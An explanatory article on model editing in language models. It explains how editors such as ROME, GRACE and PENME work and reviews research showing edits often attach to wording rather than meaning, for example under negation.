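# Do edited language models take in an edit's meaning or only its words?

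## What a model edit is and what it would mean to understand one

A model edit changes what a trained language model answers on one point, such as who holds an office or what a function is called, without retraining it. The model should give the new answer and otherwise behave as it did before. Researchers usually judge an edit by whether the new answer appears, but a model can give the new answer and still fail to act on what it implies. Several groups have built tests that check whether an edited model also acts on those implications. Most of the direct tests use open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights), because editing requires access to a model's internals.

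### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that carries what the model has computed about that token so far. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l). Here a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token's position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its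 prediction from the hidden state of the final token. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, predicts "Seattle". It produces this answer through arithmetic on its weights and has no table with a row for the Space Needle that an engineer could correct.

Training sets those weights, and they then stay fixed while the world changes. A model trained in 2019 might still give Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson of being the British prime minister, an example from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021). Knowledge of software goes out of date even faster. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues, 2025) counts 834 changes between two consecutive versions of the Android framework and 200 between versions 1.0 and 1.5 of pandas, a library for data analysis.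 Retraining would absorb such changes, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, at 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and more than $2.4 million. A developer can also put the new fact into the prompt, but then someone has to supply it every time.

### Writing an edit down

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit changes only the object, here from Seattle to Paris. Many test edits are deliberately false, like this one, so that the model cannot have already learned the new answer in training.

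*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter definition. Let θ be the original model and k the piece of knowledge to change. Editing yields a new model θ′ = F(θ, k) for which θ′(k) ≠ θ(k), while θ′(k′) = θ(k′) for every other piece of knowledge k′. Taken literally, the second condition is too strict. As the survey points out, when a country gets a new president, the answer to who the First Lady is should usually change too. A model that kept every other answer fixed would contradict itself. The condition must therefore cover only knowledge that the new fact doesn't affect, but the formula doesn't specify how to identify that knowledge.

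As a running example, suppose that a new release of Python renames math.sqrt, the function that returns the square root of a number, to math.square_root. (Python has made no such change.) As a triple, the edit is (the square-root function of Python's math library, has the name, math.sqrt → math.square_root). A function's API (application programming interface) is the name, arguments and return value through which a program uses it. Here only the name changes, and the function still takes one number and returns its square root. The consequences are easy to work out. Old programs that call math.sqrt now stop with an error, and lines that import sqrt from the math library need correcting. numpy.sqrt keeps its name because it belongs to a different library.

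With code, the edit target (the output that the edit should produce) is often a whole program. Chhetri and colleagues take a correct solution to a programming problem, replace the old call with the new one and use the altered solution as the target. Some of their invented changes are renames, such as tuple to create_tuple. Others require learning more than a new word, because they add an argument, reorder the arguments or change what the function returns.

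### Families of editors

Editing methods differ mainly in what they change. The oldest, fine-tuning, continues training on the new answer. It uses the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to make the new answer more probable. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit. Mitchell and colleagues report that it changes answers to unrelated questions and fails to carry over to related ones. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, and often changes only one layer.

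Locate-then-edit methods first identify the layers that seem to store a fact. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored the hidden states one at a time to see which ones recovered the right answer. States just before the prediction did so, as expected, but so did a cluster in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Their editor, ROME, writes the new fact into the feed-forward network of one middle layer with a small algebraic correction called a rank-one update. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. PMET separates the feed-forward network's contribution to the hidden state from attention's, so that the edit targets only the feed-forward contribution. AlphaEdit restricts the correction to directions that should leave a set of preserved knowledge unchanged.

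A memory-based method leaves the model's weights unchanged. GRACE, an editor by Hartvigsen and colleagues, adds a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model processed an input it got wrong. The value is a replacement hidden state, trained to produce the corrected output. For each new input, GRACE measures the distance from its hidden state to the nearest key. If that distance is within the entry's radius, GRACE uses the stored value in place of the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as usual. A larger radius applies the edit to more rephrasings of the original input, but also to more unrelated inputs.

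Learned editors use a second network, a hypernetwork, trained to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted weight change. This is difficult in large models because a single weight matrix can have 10,000 rows and as many columns. Mitchell and colleagues made the approach workable in their editor MEND by observing that the gradient for one example is the product of two vectors, so the hypernetwork can process those vectors instead of the full matrix. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023), which introduced the editor MALMEN, describes MEND as designed mainly for single edits. MALMEN combines the changes for thousands of facts by solving a least-squares problem, which finds the single update that best fits them all.

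Both hypernetworks learn on one fixed set of weights, but every edit changes those weights. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that editors of this type tend to fail after around 100 successive edits. The paper's editor, RLEdit, trains the hypernetwork by reinforcement learning over a whole sequence of edits. The reward depends on the current edit, how well recent edits have survived, and how small each change is.

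Zhang and colleagues classify editing methods by analogy with stages of human learning, and place those that rewrite weights in a "mastery phase". The label describes where the change is made in the model, so experiments are needed to test whether these methods produce anything like mastery.

### The three standard scores

Three scores dominate the field, under varying names. Efficacy measures success on the edited prompt itself; some authors call it reliability. Generalization measures success on rephrasings or, in work on code, on new tasks that need the edited function. Specificity, also known as locality, measures whether answers to unrelated prompts stay as they were. For the renamed function, one prompt for each might run:

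- Efficacy: "To take a square root with Python's math library, call math." The model should continue with square_root.
- Generalization: "Which function in Python's math library returns a square root?" The answer should again be math.square_root.
- Specificity: "To round a number up with Python's math library, call math." The model should still continue with ceil.

How hard it is to score well depends on the test's design. Meng and colleagues counted an edit as effective when the new object had become more probable than the old one, which is easier to meet than requiring the model to produce the new object. For example, an edit passes if the model gives the new answer a probability of 3 percent and the old one 2 percent. The choice of unrelated prompts matters at least as much. On one older test set, which drew these prompts from the whole range of possible facts, edited versions of GPT-2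 XL had specificity scores between 23 and 25 percent whichever editor made the change, and the unedited model scored 24. The group then built CounterFact, a test set that asks about near neighbours of the edited subject. It revealed differences between editors, as these results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact edits show.

| Editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
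| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME does well in every column, but a model could match those results with one simple rule. Suppose an editor makes the model write square_root wherever it was about to name Python's square-root function. The model would pass the efficacy prompt and the rephrased question. It would also pass on specificity, because the rule never applies to a question about rounding. But the rule doesn't connect the new name to what the model has stored about square roots, for example that the function takes a single number. This is lexical substitution, in which the model produces the new words without the behaviour that their meaning requires.

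With this worry in mind, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact partly to distinguish "superficial wording changes" from deeper ones, and they also had the edited models write freely. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the ROME version of GPT-2 XL named the physician Joseph Lister as his collaborator. The MEND version placed his expertise in medicine in response to one prompt but had him discovering the neutron with a physicist in response to another. Such samples are better evidence than a one-word answer. The score that summarizes them is weaker evidence than the samples themselves, because it compares their word frequencies with those of reference texts about subjects that share the new property. A model could score well by scattering medical vocabulary through Curie's biography.

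### What semantic adaptation requires

Semantic adaptation, the alternative to lexical substitution, consists of four testable behaviors: the model uses the new information correctly in new tasks, draws the right inferences from it, avoids the new words where they would be wrong, and continues to do all this when questioned.

Use in new tasks means that the model applies the edit in tasks whose wording does not point to it. For example, someone asks for a program that computes a standard deviation, and the model writes one that calls math.square_root because the calculation needs a square root. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, apply the same idea to facts. They train a model on the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F), then ask it to write code for a smart oven and check which temperature it uses.

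Inference goes a step further, to other facts that change because the edited one does. For example, a model that has adapted should predict that a five-year-old script that calls math.sqrt will fail. Zhang and colleagues group such tests under the name portability. The tests include asking about the subject under an alias, reasoning from the new fact to another one, and reversing the relation. Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits associations in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

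Withholding is different from specificity, though the two are easy to confuse. A specificity prompt concerns something unrelated to the edit, such as rounding. The harder prompts, which test withholding, concern the edited function itself but still call for the old word. Two examples are "What did the math library call this function before the change?" and "Which name should a program use if it must run on an older release?" The one-line rule above wrongly answers both with square_root.

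An edit is stable under questioning if the model keeps the new answer when challenged. Slocum and colleagues tell the edited model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and ask it to answer from first principles, or they have a second model argue against the new fact over four turns. Most of the facts in these experiments are false, so a model that gives one up after reasoning well has in a sense done the right thing. But if the edit records a real rename, a model that gives way to a sceptical user has failed.

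The definition works only where an edit's correct consequences are settled, and for many edits they are not. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might preserve it. Slocum and colleagues raise this example and deal with the problem by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the implanted fact holds. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists edits with many unknown consequences among twelve open problems in the field. An edit about a renamed function mostly avoids this problem, since running the program shows whether a call works.

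This functional standard concerns what a model does and takes no side on whether a language model understands anything in a fuller sense. Researchers in the field often use terms that suggest more. Slocum and colleagues speak of "belief depth", drawing on philosophical work about when to attribute beliefs. Besides behaviour, they measure whether a model's internal activity for an implanted claim resembles its activity for a true one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* casts doubt on this framing and devotes one of its three groups of problems to the assumption that language models have beliefs to edit. Someone who thinks talk of belief is misplaced here can still accept the tests, because a program that calls a function wrongly fails whether or not models have beliefs.

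### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose that, after the edit, a user asks for a program that computes the longest side of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 3 and 4. The answer is 5, the square root of 3² + 4².

The edit may have changed nothing. In that case, the model writes math.sqrt(3\*\*2 + 4\*\*2), and the program stops with an error in the new release. The failure is harder to notice if the model instead writes (3\*\*2 + 4\*\*2)\*\*0.5, which avoids the function altogether. The program then passes its tests, though the edit had no part in it. Chhetri and colleagues call this a workaround.

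The model might instead use the new name incorrectly. For example, it might write math.square_root(3, 4), as though the function computed something from two sides of a triangle, and Python would raise an error because of the second argument. Chhetri and colleagues call this a faulty adoption, meaning code that contains the edited API but does not behave correctly.

A model that has partially adopted the edit writes `math.square_root(3**2 + 4**2)` and gets 5, but makes mistakes on other tasks. When asked to update an old file, it corrects the calls but leaves the import line unchanged, or it renames `numpy.sqrt` too. A model that has fully adopted the edit correctly handles the triangle, the import line, the numpy call and the questions about older releases.

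A single program rarely shows which of these has happened. Faulty code may come from an error unrelated to the edit, and the correct call in the triangle program is equally consistent with partial and full adoption. The choice of measure can also hide the difference. A search of the output for the string square_root counts math.square_root(3, 4) as a success, and tests that check only the result pass the workaround. Chhetri and colleagues therefore count an adoption as correct only when the program uses the edited API and passes every test.

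## How an edit can attach to a word instead of a meaning

A locate-then-edit method changes how one or a few weight matrices transform one input, the model's internal representation of the subject's name. Words after the name don't affect that representation, so an edit can tie the name to the new answer whatever the rest of the sentence is about.

### Writing a fact into a weight matrix

A feed-forward network has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector that enters W, and the value is the product Wk. Suppose an editor has to change the model's completion of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from French to English. ROME does this in three steps.

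1. It runs the model and records the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject, "Darrieux". This is the key k. Words before the name affect the vector, so ROME averages it over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens.
2. It looks for a value m that would make the model answer "English" if W returned m at that position. Gradient descent adjusts m, while the weights stay fixed, until "English" becomes probable after the prompt. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were, so that the rest of her description survives.
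3. It changes W so that W returns m for k.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, write the third step as a least-squares problem that fits most editors in this family. The editor chooses the change Δ that minimizes

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the facts to edit and the second over a sample of facts to preserve, and λ sets how much preservation counts. With one edit and nothing to preserve, the smallest change that works is

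Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

A two-dimensional example shows the side effects. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and m = (0, 1). Then m − Wk = (−1, 1) and kᵀk = 1, so Δ has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The edited matrix W + Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) as required. Suppose a second prompt, which the editor never considered, has the key (0.8, 0.6). W returned that key unchanged, but the edited matrix returns (0, 1.4).

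For any other key k′, the edit changes the output by m − Wk multiplied by (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk), which is 0.8 here. The output for a key at right angles to the first, such as (0, 1), doesn't change. The formula doesn't depend on what the two prompts mean. The edit affects the second prompt to the extent that its key points the same way as the first prompt's key, which helps if the second prompt rephrases the first and does damage if it only resembles it.

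ROME's actual formula also takes account of the keys that W already serves. It seeks a new matrix Ŵ that maps k exactly to m and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible. Write K for the existing keys, V for their values and C for KKᵀ, which records how the coordinates of ordinary keys vary together. If the original W is the best least-squares fit to those pairs, it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. The new constraint adds one term, so that ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ for some vector Λ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

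Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (m − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. If C is the identity, the formula reduces to the simple one above. If C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the second prompt's output undergoes only a fifth of the edit's full change, moving from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). This is because its key lies close to the direction in which ordinary keys vary most, and ROME's update has little effect in that direction. This weighting can protect a key that merely resembles k, but it can't separate two prompts whose keys are identical.

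### Why "is" and "is not" share a key

Identical keys are common because the hidden state at each token in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" match word for word up to "Darrieux", so every layer computes the same numbers for both at that position, whether or not the model has been edited. W therefore returns the same output there for the plain sentence and the negated one.

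The same problem arises with the renamed Python function. The edited model should now complete "The square-root function of Python's math library is called" with math.square_root and still complete "The square-root function of Python's math library was formerly called" with math.sqrt, but both prompts have the same key at "library".

Word order matters for ordinary questions too. In the Darrieux prompt, the words "mother language" come before the name, so the key can carry some trace of them. In "Danielle Darrieux was born in", the relation comes after the name, so the key contains nothing about birth. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) gives this as the reason locate-then-edit methods tend to change what the model says about a subject whichever relation the prompt asks about. Moving the edit to the last token of the relation, where the model has seen both subject and relation, causes the opposite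 problem, because the edit then also changes what the model says about other subjects that appear with the same relation.

Editing methods nevertheless depend on the subject's last token. When Meng and colleagues moved ROME's edits to earlier or later tokens in GPT-2 XL, generalization, specificity or both became poor. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports a similar loss on KEBench, another set of test edits. When the edit moved from the subject's last token to the question's last token, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9 to 44.1 percent on the original questions and from 68.4 to 23.6 percent on rephrasings.

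The model can still avoid this error, because it forms its answer at the end of the prompt, after its layers have processed "not" and can combine it with whatever the edit placed at "Darrieux". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces how negation changes answers in unedited models, mainly Gemma 3-12B-IT. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the effect of "not" passes first to the words that name the kind of answer ("the capital of") and reaches the final token in the middle layers. It shifts that token's hidden state in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting this shift returned the model to its original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases.

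After the shift, some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) draw less on the token that holds the answer, here "Spain". Negation cut one head's attention to such tokens from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model went on to change its answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when the model wrongly repeated itself. Negation works by weakening a signal, and it fails if the signal is too strong. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a similar conflict in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models build a representation of "not Y" in their middle layers, but certain attention heads in late layers promote the positive answer anyway. Disabling late attention modules greatly improved accuracy on negated prompts.

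An edit places its new signal at the kind of token that these heads attend to. Whether "not" can weaken that signal depends on m, which gradient descent optimized only to make "English" probable after "is". There is some reason to expect the signal to be too strong. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 27 percent on a sample of facts it already got right. After ROME edits to the same model, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 98 percentage points on average. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer under negation more often when they are more confident of it. No experiment has combined these two findings, but they suggest that an edited model might ignore "not" simply because the edit made it overconfident.

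### Editing with "is not" and asking with "is"

Liu and colleagues suspect that model edits rely on shortcuts, because edits resemble adversarial attacks on image classifiers. In one such attack, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labels it a gibbon, although the picture looks no more like a gibbon than before. The noise exploits a shortcut in the network. A model edit also steers the output toward a chosen target with a small change, but to the weights instead of the input. Its objective rewards "English" after the prompt without specifying when "English" would be wrong, so they argue that the objective encourages the same sort of shortcut.

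This argument shows only that the shortcut is possible. ROME's edits carried over to 96 percent of rephrasings in GPT-2 XL, which makes them seem unlike noise fitted to a single image. But each rephrasing still contains the subject's name, and therefore produces a similar key, so the edits could still rely on the shortcut.

To test the suspicion, Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine locate-then-edit methods: MEMIT, PMET, AlphaEdit, RECT, EMMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. The edits came from four data sets: MCF (a version of CounterFact), ZsRE, WCF (another set of false facts) and MQuAKE. For each data set, a model received 2,000 successive edits in batches of 100. The researchers counted a success only when the model produced the edit target exactly, which is stricter than checking whether the target had become more probable than the old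 answer.

The experiment uses two forms of every edit and every query. A positive edit teaches "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", and a negated edit teaches "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". The query then ends in "is" or in "is not". "English" is the right continuation if the edit and query are both positive or both negated, and wrong otherwise.

In a further test, the researchers kept the positive edits but told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and say whether "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. A model that has taken in the edit should answer "true", a word that the editor never trained it to produce. The results for MEMIT show the general pattern. The second and fourth columns of figures should be low and the others high.

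| Model and data set | "is" edit, "is" query (%) | "is" edit, "is not" query (%) | "is not" edit, "is not" query (%) | "is not" edit, "is" query (%) | Judged true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MCF | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, WCF | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
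| Qwen2.5-7B, MCF | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WCF | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 14.9 |

On three of the four data sets, an edited Llama usually completed "is not" with the same answer it had been edited to give after "is". Across the nine editing methods, the rate ranged from 67 to 77 percent on MCF, 83 to 89 percent on ZsRE and 52 to 65 percent on MQuAKE. AlphaEdit, which does the most to preserve the model's other knowledge, did no better than the rest on MCF, at 73 percent.

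The reverse combination is more surprising. After edits such as "Darrieux's mother language is *not* English", Llama answered a plain question with the negated word, here "English", in 76 to 86 percent of MCF cases, depending on the editor. The mechanism helps explain this, because the key is the same for both forms of the edit and the editor searches for a value m that makes "English" probable after "is not". A value that simply promotes "English" meets that goal, but it also promotes "English" after "is".

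Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four data sets, but their figures for WCF don't fit this. When a positive edit was followed by a negated query on WCF, Llama produced the target in only 4 to 8 percent of cases, and Qwen in 2 to 15 percent. In their discussion, Liu and colleagues describe these error rates as higher than on the other data sets, but the rates in their tables are far lower. On MCF, adding "not" to the query still reduced how often Llama produced the target by 20 to 31 percentage points. The word evidently affected the later layers, though often too weakly to change the answer.

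The looser, more common rule suits negated queries poorly, because a model can rank "English" above "French" and still give a correct completion that uses neither, such as "the language she sang in". Under that rule, even WCF looks bad, with the target ahead in 76 to 81 percent of Llama's negated cases.

### How unedited models handle the same negations

Liu and colleagues do not report how the unedited model completes these prompts. If the original Llama also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", then the edited Llama makes the same mistake with the new fact that the original made with the old one, and the failure would come from the model rather than the edit.

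The nearest substitute is a test by Yoon and colleagues. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions and unfinished sentences from six benchmarks, and recorded how often a model that had answered the original correctly gave the same answer to the negated version. The prompts from one benchmark, RippleEdits, have the same form as the Darrieux sentence, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is" and "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Unedited Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its original answer 86.5 percent of the time on RippleEdits and 56.7 percent of the time on PopQA, which asks full questions.

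Those rates lie on either side of the 67 to 77 percent that the edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored on MCF. The comparison is rough because Llama 3.1 is a later release than the model Liu and colleagues edited, the facts differ, and Yoon and colleagues used a language model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Still, the figures give no sign that an edited fact resists negation more than an ordinary one.

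Qwen looks somewhat different. Unedited Qwen3.5-9B repeated its answer on 47.5 percent of the RippleEdits prompts, while edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the target after "is not" in 52 to 75 percent of MCF cases. The gap could come from the edits or from the difference between the two model generations. Stronger systems also repeated their answers on the RippleEdits prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 on 49 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Luna on 56.4 percent.

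A weakness in the original model might explain part of the result for negated edits. To find m, the editor runs the model on "is not" and works backward from the output. If "not" has little effect on the later layers, the m that makes "English" probable after "is not" will hardly differ from the one that makes it probable after "is". The negation would then be lost before the editor changed any weights.

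### What the true-or-false test adds

The true-or-false test avoids the problem of negation. On MCF, Llama labeled the new fact true in 46 to 77 percent of the scored cases, with AlphaEdit highest, but Qwen did so in only 27 to 37 percent. Both models produced the edit target far more often when asked to complete the sentence, in at least 95 percent of cases for Llama and 65 to 94 percent for Qwen. The contrast was sharpest for Llama on MQuAKE, where eight of the nine editors reached at least 91 percent on completions and none exceeded 35 percent on true-or-false judgments.

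Lexical substitution predicts this kind of gap, since "true" is not the word that the editor attached to the name. But if the edit had only swapped one word for another, the model's true-or-false judgments would probably not change, yet with AlphaEdit, Llama judged about three quarters of the scored MCF statements true. On WCF, AlphaEdit scored 65.4 percent on completions and 65.8 percent on true-or-false judgments, so there was almost no gap. Some of the new information therefore seems to affect a task whose answer shares no words with the edit.

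The way Liu and colleagues scored the test affects how strongly its results support a conclusion. They left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, which is reasonable because those answers can't be attributed to the edit. By their description, they kept statements that went from "true" to "false" and counted them as failures, which lowers the accuracy. But only "true" ever counted as correct, so a model that had become more likely to call any statement true would score well. Asking whether Darrieux's mother tongue is German, or still French, would have revealed such a tendency.

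Unlike the negated query, the fact-checking prompt also puts instructions before the subject's name, which changes the key. ROME guards against such changes by averaging its key over random openings, but a long instruction to act as a strict fact-checker is unlike a handful of random tokens. If the new key differs too much from the stored one, the edit may have little effect. That would mean the edit failed to reach this prompt, which would not show that it lacked meaning where it did take effect.

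### Is the whole approach at fault?

Liu and colleagues draw the sweeping conclusion that precise editing and semantic completeness conflict, that this conflict is intrinsic to locate-then-edit methods, and that it puts the feasibility of the field in doubt. Their results support the complaint about evaluation. Models edited with nine high-efficacy methods gave wrong answers to questions that the standard scores don't cover, so any test of editing should include cases where the new words are the wrong answer.

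These experiments don't establish the stronger claim. The WCF results are evidence against it, and unedited models fail at negation about as often. The objective is also easier to change than the word "intrinsic" suggests. ROME's search for m already includes a term that preserves predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a". An editor could add another that penalizes "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The negated query and the original would have the same key, so a single m would have to work for both, but the later layers can process the two queries differently, so a suitable m may well exist. Liu and colleagues did not try this.

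Another approach is to improve how the model handles negation before editing it. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B-IT to shift its answer further under negation when its original answer was more confident. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1 to 96.6 percent on unseen PopQA questions, and from 46.9 to 85.0 percent on five other benchmarks not used in training. Accuracy on questions without negation barely changed. If a model trained this way still gave the edited answer when "not" was added to the question, the case against the editing methods would be much stronger.

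Each model carried 2,000 edits by the end, so accumulation could also account for some of the failures, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of prompts and measured how uncertain edited models became. Uncertainty rose after edits by least-squares editors and other weight-updating methods, and the paper concludes that current evaluations substantially overestimate the reliability of even a single edit. This supports the worry about hidden damage, but it also suggests that the problem is not limited to the least-squares objective that Liu and colleagues single out. Edited models can also make the opposite error and revert to the old answer in certain contexts, which we would not expect if the edit had created a fixed link between a name and a new word.

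### Stored edits and shared words

Liu and colleagues did not test memory-based methods because, they say, these retrieve information instead of editing the model. Such methods have a similar weakness. GRACE compares a new input's hidden state h with its stored keys and applies the nearest edit i if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < δᵢ, where kᵢ is that edit's key and δᵢ its radius. This works only if prompts that should share an edit lie closer together than prompts that shouldn't.

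An entry might record a new name for sqrt in Python's math library, stored under the prompt "To take a square root with Python's math library, call math." The prompt "To take a square root with Python's cmath library, call cmath." differs by only a few letters, but it should not trigger the entry, because cmath is a separate library for complex numbers in which sqrt keeps its name. The question "Which function in Python's math library returns a square root?" should trigger the entry, even though it shares far fewer words with the stored prompt. If hidden states mostly reflect wording, any radius large enough to include the question will also include the cmath prompt.

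Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, found that a model's internal representation of an edit prompt is often closer to that of a similarly worded prompt about another subject than to that of a rephrasing. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" often lies closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". They took edit prompts from CounterFact, paired each with both kinds of prompt, and computed the straight-line distances between the representations at each layer.

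At the second layer, the prompt about the wrong subject was closer in 46 percent of cases for T5-small, 10 percent for GPT-2 XL and 11 percent for Llama-2-7b. T5-small, a much smaller model than the other two, did little better than chance. The problem tended to be mildest in the early layers after the first and to worsen toward the middle of the network. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that attention gradually blends information from separate tokens, which makes sentences with the same pattern harder to tell apart.

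Besides the right order within each pair, a codebook needs a radius that includes the rephrasings and excludes everything else. In practice, GRACE could not do both. With 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama-2-7b, it answered every edited prompt correctly and left its answers to 99.7 percent of unrelated prompts unchanged, but only 0.2 percent of rephrasings triggered the edit. Its radius was so small that the codebook worked almost like a list of exact sentences. A request for a whole program looks even less like the edit prompt than a rephrasing does, so it would be unlikely to trigger an entry.

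On ZsRE edits in GPT-2 XL, MELO, an editor with a similar codebook, behaved as if its radius were too large. It applied the edits to every rephrasing but preserved only 0.4 percent of unrelated answers. Storing several rephrasings of each edit helps a codebook generalize, but it also fills the space with entries. GRACE needed 1,682 entries for 300 CounterFact edits, and when neighbouring entries overlapped, it had to shrink their radii and lost some edits as a result.

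PENME, the remedy Rizwan and colleagues propose, leaves the language model unchanged and rearranges the space in which the codebook measures distance. A small two-layer network maps the model's representation of each prompt to a new point. The network trains on pairs of prompts, where d is the distance between their new points. For an edit and its rephrasing, the loss is ½d², which pulls the two together. For an edit and an irrelevant prompt, or two unrelated edits, the loss is ½ max(0, M − d)², which pushes them apart until they are at least a margin M apart. Each edit gets its own radius, equal to the distance to its farthest training rephrasing plus a small allowance for unseen rephrasings.

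In 500 test cases, the share where the wrong prompt was closer fell from 46% to 6.4% for T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% for GPT-2 XL, and from 11% to 0% for Llama-2-7b. The effect on editing was large. The scores below are for 2,000 CounterFact edits.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | GRACE | 100 | 0.2 | 99.7 |
| Llama-2-7b | PENME | 100 | 90.6 | 86.9 |
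| GPT-2 XL | GRACE | 100 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | PENME | 100 | 87.5 | 84.7 |
| T5-small | GRACE | 100 | 14.0 | 86.0 |
| T5-small | PENME | 100 | 80.8 | 78.7 |

PENME gives up some specificity in return. About one unrelated prompt in eight now triggers an edit in Llama-2-7b, where GRACE almost never misfired.

The training data made these tests easier than ordinary use. For each edit, the network had been trained on rephrasings, including three written by ChatGPT, and on half of that edit's irrelevant prompts. Rizwan and colleagues therefore also trained the network on 2,000 other CounterFact edits, froze it and added new edits one at a time. Generalization in Llama-2-7b fell to 81.8 percent on CounterFact, while specificity held at 87.1 percent. On ZsRE, whose questions follow different patterns, the frozen network reached 79.2 percent on generalization and 71.6 percent on specificity,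 compared with 96.6 and 98.7 percent for a network trained on the edits themselves. What the network had learned about telling meaning from wording transferred largely to new facts and less to new kinds of sentence.

A match in PENME's codebook also returns a stored string, so a correct match shows that the system recognized the question, but not that the model can reason with the answer. For longer texts, Rizwan and colleagues put the retrieved fact into the prompt and let the model continue from it. Negation is probably still a weak point, because the irrelevant prompts in CounterFact concern other subjects. The network was therefore trained to separate Pittsburgh from Portsmouth, but not "is" from "is not". The prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is not" differs from the edit prompt by one word, and PENME will return the stored twin city unless that word moves the prompt outside the radius.

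## Renamed functions tested by running the code

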